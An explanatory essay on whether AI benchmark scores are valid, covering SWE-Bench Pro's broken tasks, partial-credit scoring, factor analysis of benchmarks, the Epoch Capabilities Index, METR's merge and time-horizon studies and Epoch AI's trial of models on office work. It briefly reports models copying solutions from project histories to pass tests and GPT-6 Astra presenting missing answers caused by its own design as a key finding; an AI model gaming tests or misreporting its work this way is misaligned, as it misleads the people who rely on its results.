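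OpenAI's audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to each task's code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public set. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

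OpenAI had some reason to dislike a benchmark on which its model trailed a competitor's by more than 20 points, but outsiders had complained first. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, examined 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found many faulty tests. A commenter later checked the whole set of tasks and judged 15 to 24 percent unsolvable.

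If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, how did a model pass 80 percent? A broken task isn't always one that a model fails. OpenAI describes four kinds of fault, and they affect scores differently:

| Fault | What can happen |
|---|---|
| The tests check too little | An incomplete solution passes |
| The tests insist on details that the description doesn't mention | A correct solution fails unless it happens to match |
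| The description leaves out something that the tests require | A reasonable solution fails unless the model guesses the rest |
| The description is misleading | A model that follows it fails |

One task in the LessWrong post is to let users register on a forum with an invitation but no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so a model could ignore the main request and still pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description, in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

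The LessWrong post also identifies a task whose tests require a bug. The model has to write an operator that checks whether a value is absent from a list. The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the test requires "false". The original programmers later fixed this mistake, but the benchmark includes the tests from before the fix.

The audit's figures give a rough idea of how much each kind of fault matters. A score of 80.3 percent means that Fable 5 passed about 587 tasks. Suppose that it solved every sound task and passed every task whose tests check too little:

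| | Review by agents and a researcher | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks that Fable 5 must have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is that the tests check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Passes that this fault can't explain | 26 | 36 |

Lenient tests could therefore explain more than half of the surplus, but not all of it. Fable 5 must also have passed at least a few dozen tasks that the reviewers thought were unfair. Some of these may have been fairer than they looked, since a model can often infer an unstated detail from the surrounding code. A model can also pass by using the original fix, which it may have memorized or found. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying solutions from the projects'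 records of past changes.

Replacing SWE-Bench Pro changed the firm's ranking. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. In Anthropic's comparison, it scored nearly twice as high on SWE-Bench Pro, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the test is run.

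These problems make it hard to tell where the effective ceiling of SWE-Bench Pro is. A careful model that followed every instruction would lose the point for the two spaces, which a model that had memorized the project would get. Past a certain score, further gains may mean a model is getting better at matching the tests rather than at fixing software.

### What pass-or-fail scoring throws away

Even a fair test can stop ranking models if it records too little about what they did. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-score published results from several agent benchmarks and argue that much of the apparent saturation comes from pass-or-fail scoring.

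Dong and colleagues' best example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests where a better answer is always possible. Its official scores divide the ten best models into three groups that differ by more than chance. Dong and colleagues then rescored each attempt as a pass if it matched the median human contestant and a fail otherwise. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten ended up in a single group. Across all 145 models, nearly half of the attempts had beaten the median human, but the pass-fail scores didn't show by how much.

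The usual response to saturation is a harder test, so the researchers also tried raising the pass mark to the level of the contest winner. This split the ten best newer models into two groups, but 89 percent of the older models scored zero on every task. A pass mark that suits the newest models can therefore make the older ones impossible to compare on a fixed set of tasks.

They propose giving partial and extra credit instead:

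credit = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose that a program takes 80 seconds and an expert gets it down to 20, which makes it four times as fast. A model that also reaches 20 seconds gets a credit of 1. A model that reaches 40 seconds gets log 2 / log 4, or 0.5, and one that reaches 5 seconds gets log 16 / log 4, or 2. If the pass mark were 20 seconds, the models that reached 20 and 5 seconds would get the same score. With this kind of credit, the ten best models on ALE-Bench separate into three groups again.

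Dong and colleagues found similar differences in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where some tests measure a program's speed or accuracy but record only whether it was good enough. They ran four models on 13 such tasks and printed the measurements. Three models tied on passes. All three passed every attempt at one task, speeding up a financial calculation, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it only 1.3 times as fast. Each model attempted each task only three times, so the results are better evidence of large differences on particular tasks than of an overall ranking.

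Extra credit works only on tasks where a number can measure how good a result is. That was true of 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and of none of the 30 that the researchers sampled from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug is either fixed or not. Extra credit also didn't help on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning contests where pass-or-fail scores already separated the best models. The evidence against simply raising the pass mark comes mainly from ALE-Bench.

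The ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified each solve 76 to 80 percent of the tasks, and the differences among them could be due to chance. Together they solve 91 percent, so every agent fails some tasks that another can solve. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, this looks more like stagnation than saturation. Agents next to each other in the ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart, a gap too small to detect with 500 pass-or-fail results. The tests are also too lenient for such fine distinctions. When other researchers made them stricter, the typical agent among the top 30 lost 17.7 percent of its passes.

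How close a benchmark seems to its ceiling depends partly on the pass mark, so a pass rate means little unless you know the mark used. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, scores each attempt and normally requires 85 percent to pass. At that mark, 32 percent of attempts pass. If the mark were 75 percent, 54 percent would pass, and if it were 95 percent, only 7 percent would. The ranking stays much the same for marks between 75 and 90 percent.

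### Claims that survive saturation

A near-ceiling score is a poor signal of which leading model is better, but it can still be a good certificate. Most people who take driving lessons eventually pass the driving test, so a license doesn't show who drives best, but it does show that the holder can park and will stop at a red light. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that if a benchmark is valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task.

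Even a faulty benchmark can help us estimate a model's minimum ability. Even if Fable 5 passed all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, it also passed 338 of the other 482, or 70 percent. So it can probably solve at least 70 percent of sound tasks like these, provided that it didn't copy or remember the solutions and that the unreviewed tasks are mostly fine. We can't tell from the total score whether it can solve 75 percent or 95 percent.

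Low scores also remain useful. If most leading models score about 95 on a test and a new one scores 70, a buyer has good reason to ask why. But the top scores can't show whether progress has stopped, because even a model that improves a great deal can gain only a few points.

A benchmark can miss rare mistakes, just as a buyer's short trial can. A model with a true error rate of 0.6 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 500 questions on a test right, and a hospital that used it for 10,000 similar calculations could expect about 60 errors. A few wrong answers in the test's key would make the model's error rate even harder to judge, because its last few failures might be errors in the key.

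People can still use a saturated benchmark to measure other things. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. They corrected faults in the benchmark, added a set of less familiar tasks, and looked at efficiency and reliability as well as accuracy.

Cost may be the most useful of these for a buyer. Dong and colleagues compared four of the agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that the typical cost of an attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. If the benchmark resembles the buyer's work closely enough, a tie at the top is a good reason to choose the cheapest agent.

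## Do different benchmarks measure a shared ability?

Models that beat their rivals on one benchmark usually beat them on others too. This is probably the best argument that high scores reflect transferable capability. If scores came mostly from test-specific skill, there would be no particular reason to expect a model that did well on a math test to do well on a law exam. But scores on different tests can also rise together for other reasons.

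The psychologist Charles Spearman reported the same pattern in people in 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists study such results with factor analysis, which measures how much a set of tests has in common, and researchers now use it on AI models.

### How factor analysis works

Here are the invented scores of five models on three tests:

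| Model | Math | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 38 | 61 |
| B | 53 | 49 | 61 |
| C | 56 | 50 | 76 |
| D | 63 | 51 | 71 |
| E | 74 | 62 | 81 |

Model E ranks first on every test, and the other models rank in roughly the same order on each. The correlation is 0.84 between math and coding, 0.80 between math and law, and 0.82 between coding and law.

Suppose each score has one part that depends on something all three tests share and another part that is specific to the test, and that these parts vary independently. Call a test's correlation with the shared part its loading. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If the loadings are a for math, b for coding and c for law, we can work backward from the correlations:

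a² = (a × b) × (a × c) / (b × c) = 0.84 × 0.80 / 0.82 = 0.82.

The shared part, called a factor, therefore accounts for about 82 percent of the variation in math scores. The other 18 percent is specific to the math test and would include luck, memorized questions and practice that helps only on that test. The same calculation puts the shared part at 86 percent for coding and 78 percent for law.

With more tests, one factor rarely explains all the correlations. For example, a second factor may be needed if two coding tests correlate more strongly with each other than with any other test. Researchers then report how much of the shared variance each factor explains. Shared variance excludes whatever is specific to each test, so a factor that explains 72 percent of it explains less than 72 percent of the total variance in scores.

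The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its rule for when to stop adding them. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites one study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. The calculation also can't show what a factor represents, so researchers have to guess from the tests that load on it.

### Bigger models and newer models

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests. Zhu reports that they found an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, and a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters.

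That second correlation complicates the argument, because test scores might be related across a mix of large and small models but not among models of the same size. Foot size and vocabulary show a similar pattern in children. Between the ages of 5 and 15, children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older, but among ten-year-olds, foot size barely predicts vocabulary.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford thesis by Ryan Kearns, examines the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which ranges from spotting sarcasm to evaluating logical formulas. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It was as high as 0.93 for two tasks that involve looking up details in lists, and as low as 0.11 for a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars.

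One factor explained 72 percent of the shared variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then estimated how well a model of each size should do on each task and subtracted that from the model's actual score. This lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Models that did well for their size on one task still tended to do so on others, but less reliably.

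Kearns concludes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Kearns' preferred analysis both includes model size and rescales the scores, partly to allow for guessing. No factor dominates in that analysis, where three factors explain 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. But when Kearns rescaled the scores and left model size out, the three main factors explained almost the same shares: 41, 37 and 14 percent. Rescaling alone seems to have been enough to break up the dominant factor.

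Size can also be a cause of ability rather than a rival explanation. If larger models do better on many tasks because they have learned more, size contributes to their ability just as age contributes to a child's vocabulary. The number of parameters is also a crude measure of scale because it leaves out how much text a model trained on, so differences in training could account for some of the remaining correlation of 0.48.

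Kearns also predicted the best models' scores on each of the 19 tasks, using the models' results on the other 18 and weaker models' results on the task itself. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, and the error was smaller on every task. Results on other tasks therefore provide useful information that a model's size doesn't.

Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026 and cover 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and the main results depend on those. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

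In Zhu's three-factor analysis, the first factor explained 74.5 percent of the shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share to 59.6 percent, but the margin of error for this change is wide, from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

A leaderboard that includes models released a year apart is therefore partly a ranking by age. This is fine for someone deciding whether to replace an old model. For a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month, scores on one benchmark are probably a less reliable guide to scores on another.

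Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work or require a model to use tools over many steps. Zhu calls them economic benchmarks and asks whether they measure something the academic ones don't. The data had only one factor by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. They did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, but the estimates were imprecise.

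In a second test, however, Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark from the other 11. A plain average of the 11 explained 77 percent of the variation and three factors explained 81 percent, so the average apparently misses a little information that helps predict economic scores.

This gain isn't strong evidence of a separate economic ability. It appeared with the methods that fitted the data best but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than an average did. Each prediction could use the three other economic benchmarks, so we can't tell how accurate predictions from academic tests alone would have been.

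### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, applies the idea that one scale captures most differences between models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index scores each model's general capability as a single number and rates each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks.

No model has to take all 41 benchmarks. If several models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Researchers can then compare a model that took only the old benchmark with one that took only the new one, even if the old benchmark is now saturated.

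Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model's capability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

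This table shows what the formula implies for two real benchmarks and an invented one. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI is the set of abstract puzzles.

| Model's capability | WeirdML (difficulty 145.4, slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (difficulty 145.4, slope 0.21) | Invented harder test (difficulty 170, slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% | 8% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 17% |
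| 169 | 87% | 99% | 48% |
| 174 | 91% | Almost 100% | 58% |

The last two rows are for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable's score of 174 set a record in November 2026. The five-point gap between the models would be hard to see on ARC-AGI but easy to see on the harder test.

An overall score can obscure differences that matter to a buyer. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on a general scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the scores down by subject, using figures from before Epoch AI revised its method. In those figures, Astra led 166 to 164 overall but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering, so a software company could still have good reason to choose Fable 5.1.

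The top of the scale doesn't correspond to any particular standard of work, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, although they lead the index.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize their models for benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate those models. Because the index combines 41 benchmarks, optimizing for one of them has less effect on a model's score, but optimizing for most of them would still inflate it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more, in which case those models are further behind the leading proprietary ones than their scores suggest.

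### What do the benchmarks share?

The common factor could be a general ability that helps with many kinds of task, or a general skill at taking tests, such as giving answers in the required form. It could also arise because developers prepare their models for all the popular tests at once. A company with a large budget can afford practice material for 40 benchmarks, and its models' scores on all of them would rise together even if the practice for each one helped with nothing else.

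These explanations predict different results on new tests:

| Source of the common factor | Do leading models also lead on a test in an unfamiliar format? | Do they lead on a test that developers didn't prepare for? |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Usually | Usually |
| Skill at taking tests | Not reliably | Usually, if the format is familiar |
| Preparation for popular tests | Only if the preparation covered that format | Not reliably |

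All 19 of Kearns' tasks were multiple choice, and Kearns reports that the tests used by Ilić and Gignac came mostly from MMLU, which is also multiple choice. Skill at picking from a list of options could therefore explain part of both sets of results. It is less likely to explain Zhu's results, because Zhu's benchmarks also include tasks that a model carries out at a command line or with other tools. Scores on the economic benchmarks were almost as closely related to academic scores as to one another. A broader test-taking skill could still explain part of the results, since nearly all benchmarks set a well-defined task and score the result by a fixed rule.

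The best check for preparation would use tests that nobody had heard of when the models were trained, in formats that developers don't usually practice. The existing evidence is less direct, but most of it suggests that preparation isn't the main source of the common factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, found no significant difference between capability estimates from advertised and unadvertised benchmarks. A general index also sorted models into the right broad tiers on Thai legal questions, which few developers are likely to have practiced for. When researchers gave 61 smaller models equal practice, a single component explained more of the variation in their scores. It should have explained less if unequal preparation had been the main source of the common factor.

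Preparation probably explains some of the correlation between benchmarks, though. Newer models scored higher than older ones with the same compute on both MMLU and GSM8K, but that lead disappeared once all the models had been trained for the tests. The lead would have strengthened the correlation between the two tests in any sample that mixed old and new models. Release date is also closely tied to Zhu's first factor.

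Even if nobody practices for the tests, there may be no single general ability. Suppose models have four unrelated abilities, and each of four tests depends equally on a different set of three. Any two tests then share two of their three abilities, so their correlation is 2/3. Factor analysis would find one factor with the same loading on every test, although no single ability produces it. Real benchmarks also overlap. For example, a law exam and a math word problem both require careful reading.

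A buyer may not care whether the common factor is one ability or several that tend to occur together, since a high score on one test is good evidence about the others either way. The difference matters more to a developer deciding what to train. Models that score higher on one test usually score higher on others, but this correlation doesn't show that training for one test would improve results on the rest. Agents trained in one simulated environment, for instance, improved far less in others.

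### Predicting answers to individual questions

If models have several distinct abilities, a profile of those abilities should predict results on unfamiliar tasks better than a single score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

Researchers wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A language model then rated every question on every scale. A puzzle about whether all A are B might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding what other people believe.

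A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. An average benchmark score would predict the same chance of failure on this question as on any other.

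For their main predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each model to estimate the model's chance of success from a question's demands. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84 percent of the time on familiar tasks, 81 percent on tasks left out of its training, and 75 percent on whole benchmarks left out. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well as the program on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones.

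Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This may loosely describe a different figure, since in the 2025 version of the paper, the paired comparison figures for GPT-4o are 88 percent on familiar tasks and 85 percent on new ones.

The profiles also suggest that the shared factor can be divided into separate abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improved logic and math even in fairly small models. Two models with the same average score could therefore be good at different things.

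Most of the 20 benchmarks required several abilities at once. A civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales. Zhou and colleagues found that some tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they couldn't show how well a model would handle harder questions of the same kind.

The 75 percent for new benchmarks is a good result for kinds of questions the program had never seen, but it leaves plenty of room for error. All the predictions were about answers to test questions, and few of the tasks required a model to take a series of actions and adapt to what happened. The largest drops on new benchmarks were for reasoning models. The researchers think this is partly because they had too few questions hard enough to make those models fail.

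## Do benchmark scores predict useful work?

To check whether benchmark scores predict useful work, evaluators can give models real jobs and compare the results with their scores, much as employers learn how informative a diploma was by watching the graduate work. Real jobs are the hardest test of transfer because much paid work lacks the clearly stated tasks and fixed scoring rules that a second benchmark would still have, even if it covered a new subject.

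A good study needs tasks that somebody wanted done for reasons other than testing a model. The judges should be people who would have to use the result, since they notice faults that a scoring program doesn't check for. Researchers also need benchmark scores for the same models, ideally on the same tasks, so that any gap between the scores and the judges' ratings comes from the stricter standard rather than harder tasks. Few studies meet all these conditions, partly because skilled people's time is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that just timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

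### Would the maintainers accept the code?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closest to this standard in a study from March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which proposed changes to accept, or "merge", into an open-source project's code. They came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from the programming tools Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from a model.

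Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all accepted years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of them, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68 percent. For example, a model with a merge rate of 34 percent gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50 percent.

After this correction, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. In METR's summary, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The models passed about 56 percent of the tasks on average, so by that measure maintainers would have merged patches for only about 21 percent and rejected more than 60 percent of the passing patches. The correction reduces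 the rejected share to about 45 percent.

The 68 percent is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't allow for this. The gap would shrink to about 18 points if the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches were 55 percent, and grow to about 30 if it were 81 percent. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and that would make the gap look too large. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require, and that helped the models. The gap appeared in all three projects and was largest for pytest, at 43.1 points, though only one person reviewed the pytest patches.

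Some of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. A company that only wants a bug fixed might accept the first kind. But METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

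The tests can also reject correct solutions, a known problem with SWE-bench Verified. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches across 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. OpenAI's audit found many more such faults, but it covered only tasks that its own model struggled with, and METR didn't choose its patches at random either.

METR's most important caveat is that each model got one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas human programmers usually submit a patch and fix it after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. So the study is weak evidence about the limits of the models' ability, but good evidence about how to read the score. It would be badly wrong to assume that a model scoring 60 percent would resolve 60 percent of such bugs unaided. The newest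 model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better.

### The same models in a different order

METR also expressed the results as time horizons, the measure it is best known for. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. To estimate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is

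chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^slope).

If the slope is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The table gives two time horizons for each model, one using the benchmark's tests to determine success and the other using the maintainers' judgment.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
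|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first in both columns, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. Six of the ten pairs of models are in the same order in both columns, three are in the opposite order and one is tied, so Kendall's tau is only 0.3. With five models and such rough estimates, tau could easily be very different in another sample. GPT-5's drop is more convincing than the correlation, because METR also found that its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

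The test scores and the maintainers' judgments of the code also improved at different times. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, nine more patches passed the tests, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, only three more passed, but the code got better. The test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the merge rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore clear evidence about the level of the scores, but it provides almost no evidence about whether useful work improved as fast.

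The ranking holds up better on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. Here are the rates for three models from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, next to the scores on SWE-Bench Pro that Anthropic published in June 2026:

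| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Freelance projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |

The three models rank in the same order by coding score and by automation rate, although fixing bugs has little in common with animating a video. That would happen by chance one time in six, so the match is only mildly encouraging. The sizes of the gaps don't match. Fable 5's coding score is about 1.2 times that of Opus 4.8, but its automation rate is nearly twice as high. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scores usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, which seems about right here.

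No one could have guessed from a coding score of 80 percent that the model would also fail on five out of six freelance projects. The success rate is rising fast, though, since the best agent managed only 2.5 percent when the index came out. Part of that rise comes from better software around the models rather than the models themselves.

### Time horizons, from one hour to 27

A time horizon is measured in hours of human labor, so it seems to solve the problem of translating a score into work. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. The update also put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with a long-run figure of around seven months from 2019 to 2025.

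The length of METR's time horizons in hours is less certain than the trend. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly saturated the test, so the estimate depended on a few long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

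Progress may be uneven even if the doubling time is reliable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 models, that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

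The type of task matters more for predicting useful work. A 27-hour horizon applies to tasks whose answers a program can check. On the same tasks in the merge study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 50 minutes when a program checked the work and 8 minutes when maintainers judged it. Nobody knows whether a newer model's horizon would shrink by a similar factor under maintainers' judgment.

Kinniment and colleagues also tried tasks that are harder to score. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found clearly useful. Models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too,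 so these results show that their judgment is behind, but not that it is falling further behind.

AI progress may be faster in some fields than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speedup on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can easily check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. It found no speedup on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of earlier data there, which makes a change hard to detect.

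### Tasks that researchers hand over

AI companies can watch their own staff use the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Because the people who set these tasks wanted the results, these success rates are better evidence of usefulness than most benchmark scores. But success varies widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and failed 75 percent of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

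A rough calculation suggests that AI performance on this work has improved about as fast as METR's time horizons, from a much lower level. If these tasks typically take three hours and the slope in the time horizon formula is 1, success rates of 23 and 46 percent imply horizons of 0.9 and 2.6 hours. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every 4.6 months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's tasks. A flatter curve would narrow that difference or even reverse it. But the 2.6-hour horizon is still only about a tenth of the 27 hours for METR's tasks.

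The success rate could misrepresent the pace of progress because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. It will understate progress if they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks agents are good at and assign more of those.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the same data more pessimistically. Naam estimates that benchmark-based figures overstate the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time by a factor of 33 for OpenAI's internal work and 41 for Google's, and argues that the gap is growing. These ratios depend on converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, which could introduce errors. An 80 percent standard is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If one task in five is impossible as the researcher described it, an agent has to complete all the rest to reach 80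 percent. Naam discusses this objection, which probably doesn't explain all of a 33-fold difference but could explain a good part of it.

AI that can complete research tasks may still not make research faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, and that agents could do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks. Similarly, open-source programmers in METR's early 2025 study worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could already resolve 40 to 52 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

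### The highest scorers try a job at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, which publishes the index, tested models on its own office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

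Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. This doesn't mean they could do 65 percent of the job, because all of their work would have needed revision or been discarded, and the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them a word limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

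Mistakes like that are rare on benchmarks because whoever wrote the benchmark has already designed the experiment. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis and worse where they had to pick up a style from examples or decide what a result meant.

GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but they tied on the work. Eleven tasks are too few to rule out a small real difference. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, so the index's broad ordering was roughly right, as benchmark orderings tend to be.

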